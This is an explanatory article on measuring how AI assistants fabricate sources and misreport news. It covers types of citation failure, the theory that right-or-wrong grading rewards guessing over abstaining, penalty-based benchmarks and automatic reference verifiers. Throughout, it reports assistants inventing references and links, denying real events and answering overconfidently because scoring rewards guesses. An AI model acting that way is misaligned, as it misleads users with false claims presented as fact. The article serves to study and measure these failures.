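# Testing whether AI assistants fabricate sources and current events

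## What counts as a fabricated source or an invented event

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. Many of its answers cite papers, court cases or news pages, and some of these sources don't exist. Assistants also report events that never happened and deny events that did. All these errors are usually called hallucinations, and since at least 2023 researchers have tried to measure how often they occur. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier estimates that between 14% and 95% of citations are hallucinated. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models, but some comes from differences in what researchers tested, what they counted as a hallucination and what total they divided by.

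### How an assistant produces an answer

AI assistants are built on language models, which generate text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. A model learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, from which it retains patterns rather than a searchable record. If a text appeared often enough in the training data, the model may be able to reproduce it accurately, so it can usually give the correct details of a famous paper. For an obscure paper, it can still produce a plausible title, authors and journal, but with no guarantee that they belong together. The way developers train and score models helps explain why they do this instead of declining to answer.

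A model's training data also contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. This date is less exact than it sounds. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for developers using its Claude models, lists two dates for each model: the end of the training data, and an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the page lists January 2026 and August 2025, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, gives August 2025 as the end of the training data.

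A model's own answer is not enough to establish its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's stated cutoff, the model's own answer and the dates suggested by tests of its knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model's answer was April 2024, while the tests placed boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. The cutoff can also vary by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) found that effective cutoffs for particular resources were far from the reported ones, partly because the contents of a web crawl do not match the crawl's date. Someone who uses a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice may therefore get the 2022 tax code. Anyone writing test questions about events "after the cutoff" has to leave a margin of some months.

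A model that answers from training alone works closed-book. Most assistants can now also search the web, and they follow much the same steps. Google says that Gemini receives the user's question, determines whether a search could improve the answer, generates one or more queries, processes the results and returns an answer with its sources.

Assistants that can search the web sometimes don't. Google and OpenAI both let the model decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and facts that may have changed, and answers directly on established facts, mathematics or creative writing. Developers can change when it searches through the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for the bibliographic details of well-known papers with search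 on, it skipped the search in 12.2% of cases. The harm was limited because the papers were famous and the model still got about 85% of the details right. If a model skips the search when asked about last week's election, it has only training data from before the election, and will probably give an outdated answer, deny that the election happened or invent details.

When an assistant does search, its query may be too vague or may repeat a mistaken assumption from the user's question, so the right page never comes up. The search may also return old pages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected real cases with the BBC. In one case from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden was not one of them. Copilot had accurately relayed a Canadian news story from 2023, but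 Sweden joined in 2024.

An assistant can cite an accurate source and still give a wrong answer. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the source it cited reported that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A tester who looked only at the wrong answers would group this case with the NATO case, but better search results would have fixed only the NATO error.

Adding citations is the last step in the process, which Anthropic illustrates with a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first writes that it will search, then issues the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns a Wikipedia page, and the model writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The system attaches the page's address, its title and an excerpt of at most 150 characters to that sentence. The excerpt contains the date but not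 the town, so a reader must open the page to check the whole claim.

A link of this kind comes from the search results and should at least exist. But a model can also write a link or reference directly into its text, with nothing tying it to a retrieved page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that systems that read many pages combine patterns from real addresses into plausible ones that don't work. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the systems' internals.

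### Types of failure

The examples in the following table all concern an invented town, Port Halvery. Suppose two invented researchers, Okafor and Lind, published one study of it, *Flooding in Port Halvery*, in 2019.

| Failure | Meaning | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A reference or link to a source that never existed | The assistant cites *Storm Drains of Port Halvery* by Okafor and Lind, who wrote no such study |
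| Corrupted citation | A reference to a real source with wrong details, such as authors, year, title or identifier | The assistant cites the flooding study but names Okafor and Brandt as its authors |
| Unsupported citation | A reference to a real source that does not back the claim | The assistant cites the flooding study for a fall in house prices, which the study never mentions |
| Stale link | A link to a page that once existed and no longer loads | The assistant links to a flood map that the council took down last year |
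| Invented event | Something that the assistant reports as having happened and that did not happen | The assistant describes a dam failure in March; the town has no dam |
| Denied event | A real event that the assistant says did not happen | The harbour bridge collapsed in April; the assistant calls the collapse a rumour |
| Outdated answer | An answer that was once true and is no longer true at the time of asking | The assistant names the mayor who left office in May |
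| Accepted false premise | An answer that builds on an untrue assumption in the question | Asked why the town banned bicycles, the assistant gives three reasons; the town never banned them |

Research teams draw the line between fabricated and corrupted citations in different places. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 references that GPTZero, an AI detection company, had flagged in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A single coder classified 66 as entirely invented and 27 as a mix of real and false details. One of the 27 referred to a real paper on multistep reasoning but left out two of its authors, added someone who didn't write it, and gave the wrong conference and year.

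Ansari counts this as a hallucinated citation. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, would too, because it applies the label to every reference with errors in two or more fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, uses the term only when repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the reference contains verifiably false details. The reference to the reasoning paper would probably not qualify under that rule, since anyone can find the paper. The table classes it as a corrupted citation. A team that counts such references as fabrications will report a higher rate than a team that does not, even if both examine the same list.

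A citation counts as fabricated if the work it names never existed, even if the model copied the citation from another source. Ansari found one non-existent paper on depth estimation cited in an earlier preprint, and infers that a model may have picked it up there. A working link is also weak evidence that a cited work exists. Another reference in the set had a valid identifier that opened a real paper with a different title and different authors.

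Dead links are hard to classify because a page that has been removed and a page that never existed produce the same error message. Rao and colleagues classify a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it doesn't. A real page that the archive never saved therefore counts as hallucinated.

The types of event failure also overlap, as three responses from the EBU's collection show. When a user asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception", although the two had spent over nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. That is a denied event, whereas Copilot gave an outdated answer when it said in June 2025 that the astronauts should be back in February. Gemini also treated Donald Trump's re-election as a hypothetical possibility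 after the 2024 vote, which is best classed as outdated unless the answer goes on to claim that he lost.

When a question contains a false premise, the user introduces the falsehood and the assistant errs by building on it. Testers have to plant such premises deliberately to check for this error, and the EBU's researchers did not focus on questions of this type. A single answer can also combine failures from both halves of the table. When asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a non-existent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", inventing both the policy and the page.

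### The systems under test

The same model name can refer to quite different systems. Researchers often use a programming interface (API), which passes text to a model and returns its output without the app that ordinary users see. Such a test measures the trained model alone unless the tester adds a search tool, in which case it measures a search-augmented model and the settings also matter. OpenAI, for instance, offers an older option in which the model always retrieves pages before it answers, and a newer one in which it may or may not search. Rao and Callison-Burch sent each request as a single message, with search on and no system prompt. This allows a clean comparison between models, but few people use an assistant that way.

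A deep research agent runs many searches in sequence and writes a long report. Microsoft says such an agent opens and reads many pages, combines what it finds into a heavily cited response, and may take several minutes. The two agents that Rao and colleagues examined produced 41 and 113 links per question, compared with 3 to 24 for the search-augmented models. The category has since become harder to define. OpenAI has described an intermediate mode, agentic search, in which a reasoning model analyses its results and may search again. The company now directs developers who need multi-step research to its general model, set to a higher reasoning effort.

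The consumer product runs a model with the company's own system prompt and search settings, and it may also route each question to one of several models. An outside tester usually cannot see any of this, and the company can change it from week to week. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from four such products: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Developers and auditors disagree about whether results from the interface carry over to the product.

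### Rates per reference and rates per answer

Suppose an assistant answers a question and lists ten references. Two of the works do not exist. One exists, but the assistant has given the wrong authors. Two more exist and have correct details but do not support the claims attached to them, and the other five are sound.

The fabrication rate per reference is then 20% (2 in 10), the share of faulty references is 50% (5 in 10), and the share of answers that contain a fabrication is 100% (1 in 1). All three figures are correct. A checker who compared the references with a library catalogue would count only 30% as faulty, because catching the two unsupported citations requires reading the sources. If the assistant now answers nine more questions with ten sound references each, the share of fabricated references falls to 2% and the share of answers that contain a fabrication falls to 10%.

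Long lists push up the rate per answer. If every reference has the same independent chance *p* of being a fabrication, the chance that a list of *n* references contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5%, the formula gives 14% for three references, 40% for ten and 87% for forty. Fabrications tend to cluster, so the share of affected documents is smaller than the formula suggests. The 100 fabricated references in Ansari's set came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and a few of these papers contained between four and thirteen each. The fabricated share of all references in the proceedings would be far lower than 1%, since a conference paper typically lists dozens.

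The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Rao and colleagues classed 7.4% of the links from GPT-4.1 mini as hallucinated, about twice the 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research agent. But GPT-4.1 mini gave roughly three links per question and the agent gave 41. Over the 100 questions in the test, that is about 22 fabricated links from GPT-4.1 mini and 144 from the agent. A reader who plans to check every link will prefer the agent's lower rate, but the agent's reports are more likely to contain at least one false link.

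Some studies count units smaller than the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch scored up to nine details of each entry separately, including author, year and page numbers. They found that 83.6% of the details were correct, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Other studies count whole answers and include faults of every kind. The EBU found at least one significant issue in almost half of all answers, but it counted poor context and opinion presented as fact as well as false sources, so its figure is not comparable to a 3.5% rate per link.

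## Why models guess, and how scoring rules reward guessing

In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of a doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. None of the assistants searched the web. Each gave a different title, and all three titles and years were wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), explains such answers in two steps. The first stage of training makes errors likely on facts that the training data barely covers, and the usual tests then reward models for guessing instead of abstaining (declining to answer or saying that they don't know).

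### From judging statements to generating them

A model first learns from a large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which further training (post-training) turns into an assistant. The mathematical part of the argument is about base models.

A base model gives every possible statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then set up a sorting task. Half of the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it generates text then obeys

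error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance. Here, calibration requires only that the share of the model's output above the threshold match the share of the training text above it. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

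The proof considers the two ways the sorting can fail. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates it at least that often. If the model rejects many true statements, much of the training text falls below this threshold, and a calibrated model must draw a similar share of its output from there. Valid statements are few compared with errors, so most of that output is false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the task.

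### Facts that appear only once

Sorting correct statements from incorrect ones is easy where the data has a pattern, as in spelling, and hard where it has none, as with birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. It rests on an estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of further statements would concern people whose birthday the corpus doesn't give. A calibrated base model still produces dates for these people about as often as ordinary text does, and nearly all of them are wrong.

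The 2025 paper extends this result to models that receive questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose a corpus holds 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears only once, so s is 0.20. The second term is about 0.005 because each person has 364 wrong dates, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must therefore err on at least 18% of birthday questions. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible. With one million statements and the same s, the bound drops below 8%,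 and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the training data contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer that no other fact helps to predict, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data and unfamiliar questions would only raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala, whose version allows only one fact per document, are more cautious. They concede that hallucination might be less likely with real documents, which contain several facts.

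Other research has found limits too. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the 2023 bound, which makes fewer assumptions about unseen facts, becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship empirically and found that the size of the effect varied widely with model type, capacity and data. It also notes that outsiders often cannot measure miscalibration because they don't know the true distribution of facts. The theory is therefore a better guide to which facts a model will get wrong than to how often.

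### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on such questions, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a model with a 40% chance of naming the right reference averages 0.4 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

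Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions may still score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Scoring by accuracy alone can make a model that guesses look better than one that abstains. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so a tendency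 to guess can carry over into the next model.

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a test should reward only answers that have a better than *t* chance of being right, a wrong answer must cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). The model that is 40% sure of its reference now expects 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points from guessing, so it does better to abstain.

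| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess that is 40% likely to be right | Expected score of a guess that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties of this kind are old, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers also state the penalty in the question itself, because the right penalty depends on how the model will be used. A made-up expansion of an acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They would also add penalties to the mainstream benchmarks, since developers pay less attention to specialised hallucination tests.

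### A penalty in use: AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test with such a penalty, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It originally contained 6,000 questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models have no search or other tools, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). When the correct figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. The score is

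100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, each answering 39% of questions correctly, but their published figures imply that Grok 4 answered about 39% wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but came first, with a score of 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

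Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the old one.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but ranks third because it also answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Going by its published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude would lead by nine points. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the same answers would give Gemini about 45 and Claude about 2. The models might have answered differently if the test's instructions had stated the penalty.

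Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", i/(p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is roughly 70%, although the model gave wrong answers to only about 22 in every 100 questions.

Both measures can give a good score to a model that rarely answers. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth at launch. No model came close to doing this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate is more vulnerable to this problem. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Such a small model is unlikely to know much, so it probably abstained on most questions. Any report of a low error rate should therefore include the abstention rate.

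### What the theory predicts for citations and news

Kalai and Vempala don't think their bound explains why models invent references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, so few references occur only once in the training data, except perhaps very recent publications. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

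The grading argument fills part of this gap. When a model has retained little about a paper, whatever the reason, right-or-wrong grading favours giving a complete, specific reference over admitting ignorance. If both arguments are right, models should fabricate more citations on obscure topics, where each work is rarely mentioned, and for recent work, which had little time to be mentioned before the training cutoff. Experiments with search turned off have tested both predictions.

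They also suggest that corrupted citations should occur with fairly well-known papers. A paper's title and authors appear wherever someone mentions it, while its page numbers and identifier appear less often. A model may therefore reproduce the title correctly and guess the rest.

Models should also make more errors about news from the last weeks before the training cutoff, because the training data has little coverage of it. The theorems assume a world that doesn't change, so they don't cover events after the cutoff, but the grading argument still applies. A closed-book model that has learned to answer every question is unlikely to admit that it doesn't know about those events.

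Models should fabricate less when the instructions or the scoring reward abstention. But a model that withholds every reference it is 40% sure of also withholds the four in ten that would have been right.

The theory fits requests for lists less well. The theorems are about the error rate per answer, so a list of ten references with one invented counts the same as a list with all ten invented. A model asked for ten references can also avoid fabrication by giving only the three it has retained well. Whether it does so depends on how its developers scored short lists during training.

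### Objections and replies

One objection is that the bound describes base models without search, while most people use post-trained assistants that can search. Kalai and colleagues agree that the bound describes base models, and note that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every other question. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

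They reply that the grading argument holds for any system, including one that searches. When a search turns up nothing convincing, a guess still scores better than an abstention, and some questions have no answer that a search could find. This is a fair defence of the grading argument, but it doesn't extend the bound to assistants that search. It also doesn't cover errors that an assistant makes after finding the right page, as when ChatGPT named Francis as pope while citing a report about his successor. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, since a system could check its answer against the text. The theory therefore does little to explain unsupported citations.

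A second objection is that better grading may not change what models do. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and told them how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but they remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

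Their answer is that grading also works through developers. In the same experiment they tried a simple safeguard: the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

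The result shows that penalties can make one safeguard worth adopting, but the experiment changed only the prompts and the procedure for answering, so it doesn't show that a model trained under such scoring would fabricate less. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores doesn't show this either. The best accuracy rose from 39% to 68% in about a year, even though the questions had become harder, so much of the improvement came from models that knew more.

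## Checking whether a cited work exists

Researchers have to count fabricated references to tell whether models fabricate fewer than before, and a single experiment can produce hundreds of thousands of references. Most large studies therefore use an automatic verifier, a program that searches for each cited work and decides whether it exists. Finding the work confirms that it exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that it was fabricated, because the program may have misread the reference or searched databases that don't list the work. Researchers can look up a dead link in a web archive, but no single register lists every book, paper and report. The fabrication rate that a study reports therefore depends partly on its verifier.

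### CiteVerifier

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references and received 331,809 usable ones. Their verifier, CiteVerifier, first splits each reference into authors, title, venue and year. It looks for the title among the references it has already checked, then in DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and Google Scholar. If none of these has the work, it searches the open web, which helps with technical reports and papers too new for the databases. If this fails too, the program may have split the reference in the wrong place, so a language model splits the original text again and the search starts over.

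The program then compares the title in the reference with the titles it has found, and accepts the reference if the closest one scores above 0.9. The score is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one title into the other. Identical titles score 1. If the distance is divided by the length of the longer title, as it usually is, an 80-character title can contain seven wrong characters and still pass. Shorter titles can contain fewer errors. *Flooding in Port Halvery* has 24 characters, so a citation of *Floods in Port Halvery*, which is three changes away, would score 0.875 and fail.

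Xu and colleagues based the threshold on two sets of scores. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3% of the references that the models wrote. The first figure suggests that the threshold rarely rejects real works. The second is the share of the models' references that the program rejected, so it doesn't measure how many fabrications scored above 0.9 and passed.

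The team got better evidence by checking 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand, drawn at random from the models' output. All 400 accepted references were valid, and 392 of the rejected ones were invalid. Of the other eight, four were not papers, three were poorly indexed and one belonged to another field. If 2% of all rejected references were real, as in this sample, the share of invalid references would fall only slightly, from 50.3% to 49.3%.

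### Naser's weighted score

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a verifier that also considers authors and year. It searches Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three large databases of scholarly works, and scores each reference out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. A score of 80 or more makes a reference "confirmed", 65 to 79 makes it "probable", and anything lower makes it "hallucinated".

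The table below applies both verifiers to references based on an invented study, *Flooding in Port Halvery* (Okafor and Lind, 2019), assuming that one correct author out of two earns half the author points and a wrong year earns no points.

| Reference | What it is | CiteVerifier | Naser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor and Brandt, *Flooding in Port Halvery*, 2019 | Corrupted | Accepted | 60 + 10 + 20 = 90, confirmed |
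| Okafor and Lind, *Flooding of Port Halvery*, 2019 | Corrupted | Accepted | 36 + 20 + 20 = 76, probable |
| Brandt and Moss, *Flooding in Port Halvery*, 2017 | Corrupted | Accepted | 60 + 0 + 0 = 60, hallucinated |
| Okafor and Lind, *Storm Drains of Port Halvery*, 2019 | Fabricated | Rejected | 17 + 20 + 20 = 57, hallucinated |

The two verifiers agree on the fabricated work but not on all the corrupted citations. The weighted score gives a citation with an invented title 40 points if its authors and year match a real paper, so moderate overlap between the two titles is enough to bring the total to 65.

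Naser's main results count only confirmed references as real, so probable references are counted as hallucinated. On this basis, 41.7% of the 69,557 references were hallucinated. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 65 reduces this to 17.4%, based on the published counts, and moves Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last among the ten models.

To test the verifier, Naser drew 75 references from each category and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with web search, look for them. The model judged all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the hallucinated ones to be real. The last figure means that the verifier counted real works as fabrications, so the reported hallucination rates are too high. Naser concludes from it that the rates are "conservative estimates of true hallucination", but a conservative estimate of a problem normally understates it. Naser's discussion of limitations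 more accurately calls the rates "upper bounds".

The 71 real works among the probable references affect the fabrication rate much more than the eight among references scoring below 65. If the validation results hold for the whole dataset, only about 5% of the probable references and 89% of those below 65 were fabricated. The overall rate would then be about 17% instead of 42%. Many of the probable references may still have wrong details, since a perfect match scores 100, but those would be corrupted citations of real works rather than fabrications.

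The validating model may also have made mistakes. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them valid, with search enabled. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing, and they rejected 70% of the valid references. GPT-4.1-mini was not among the models tested, and the task was stricter because the authors, year and venue also had to be correct. Xu and colleagues warn that their search setting may not have activated the models' full search tools. Even so, the result is a reason to have people check at least part of a validation sample.

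### Correcting a rate for the verifier's errors

Researchers who have checked a sample of both accepted and rejected references can correct the measured rate. Let *m* be the share of references that the verifier rejected, *a* the share of rejected references that are real, and *b* the share of accepted references that are fabricated. Then

true rate = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b.

Suppose a verifier rejects 400 of 1,000 references, giving a measured fabrication rate of 40%. If 10.7% of the rejected references are real, as in Naser's lowest category, about 43 of the 400 exist and 357 are fabricated. If no accepted reference is fabricated, the true rate is about 36%.

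Fabrications among the accepted references push the rate back up. If 5% of the 600 accepted references are fabricated, that adds 30 fabrications, and the true rate is about 39%. At 7.1%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the measured 40% is correct. At 10%, the true rate is about 42%, so the measured rate is too low.

Because the samples are small, the 8 real works found among 75 rejected references mean that real works could plausibly make up 5% to 20% of all rejected references, which puts the corrected rate between 32% and 38%. Finding no fabrications among 75 accepted references is compatible with about 4% of all accepted references being fabricated, which would add 2.4 percentage points to the corrected rate.

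The shares *a* and *b* also change with the material. When Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references from published papers, it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them, and only 739 were invalid: 603 works that nobody could trace and 136 references with wrong details. Another 1,301 were valid, and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. CiteVerifier's rejections were right only 29% of the time, compared with 98% for references written by models. Fabrications are rare in published papers, so false alarms can outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is very low.

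The team again checked 400 accepted references and found no errors. For published papers, this is weak evidence, because finding no errors in 400 references is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, 2.2 million references would include about 16,000 invalid ones, more than twenty times the number the team found.

False alarms can account for an entire result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) revisits an audit of 50 survey papers on language models. The audit's first version reported that 17% of the citations could not be resolved, and presented this as a sign of widespread hallucination. The original program read the references from PDF files. It captured stray text along with valid identifiers, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

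For the second audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files, searched several databases and checked doubtful cases by hand. İlter never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. None of the 939 citations that the first version had classed as phantoms was fabricated. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of these were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

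### What titles and databases miss

A verifier that compares only titles accepts any citation with the right title, even if the authors are wrong. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation because they were looking for untraceable works, and they describe their count in published papers as a likely lower bound. Title matching can also reject a real work. One paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane, with the correct authors and conference, but the real title is much longer and spells out the abbreviations. The researchers found it only after an extensive search by hand.

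Fabrications that borrow from real works are harder to detect. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references matched a real work's subject but had invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine also carried the real work's correct identifier. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) still includes authors in the test. Its program, RefChecker, searches several bibliographic sources, then runs a web search for any references it couldn't resolve. In one large scan, checking cost about four cents per paper. RefChecker counts a reference as hallucinated if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, but ignores differences in venue and year, which often arise when a preprint becomes a published paper. This rule catches serious misattributions that title matching would miss,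 but the resulting hallucination rate includes some corrupted citations of real works as well as fabricated ones.

Databases also have gaps. DBLP covers computer science, and the larger scholarly databases are weaker on books, reports and work in languages other than English. Naser warns that records may also be poorer in law, the humanities and many social sciences. A verifier that treats every missing record as a fabrication will report a higher fabrication rate in these fields even if the models do equally well in them. Naser found more hallucinated references in structural engineering than in AI, which has far more of its literature online. Gaps in the databases could explain part of that difference, but 75 rejected references are too few to show how much.

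Very new work raises a similar problem. The theory predicts that models fabricate more references to recent papers, but databases take time to list such papers, and these gaps can produce the same pattern in the results.

A database entry does not always prove that a work exists, either. Xu and colleagues found a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that appeared in Google Scholar only because other papers had cited it. The journal's archive contained no such article, and the volume and page numbers didn't fit that year's issues. A verifier that accepted any Google Scholar entry would have accepted this one. The researchers suspect that some such works are internal or restricted papers, but they count them as untraceable.

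### How well automatic checkers perform

*CiteAudit* provides 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references for testing such programs. In the larger part of the collection, the researchers made 2,500 fakes by altering real references: they reworded or invented titles, added or removed authors, and changed venues, years and identifiers. The smaller part contains 467 faulty references that occurred naturally in scholarly work. Because many of the fakes cite real works with incorrect details, a program that checked only whether a work exists would do badly on this test even if its checks were always correct.

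The following table shows how many fakes each checker caught and how many real references it wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Altered references: fakes caught | Altered references: false alarms | Natural errors: fakes caught | Natural errors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark team's own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
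| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on the altered references but flagged nearly half of the real references in the other set. The benchmark team argues that its altered references resemble natural errors, partly because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out false alarms, which rose from 17% to 47%. The team also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search when told to, which may explain some of their poor results. The team's own system did best, though the team also built the test.

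Even 5% is a high rate of false alarms when fabrications are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 references are fake. A checker with the winning system's error rates would catch 95 of them but also flag about 511 real references, giving a measured rate of 6.1% instead of 1%. If *d* is the share of fakes that a checker catches and *r* is the share of real references it wrongly flags, one can work back to the true rate:

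true rate = (m − r)/(d − r).

With *m* at 6.06%, *d* at 95.1% and *r* at 5.16%, this gives 1%. If *r* were 4% instead, the true rate would be 2.3%. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate was zero on one part of a benchmark and 48% on another, so applying a benchmark's *r* to a different set of references is risky. It is safer to estimate *r* by checking a sample of the study's own references.

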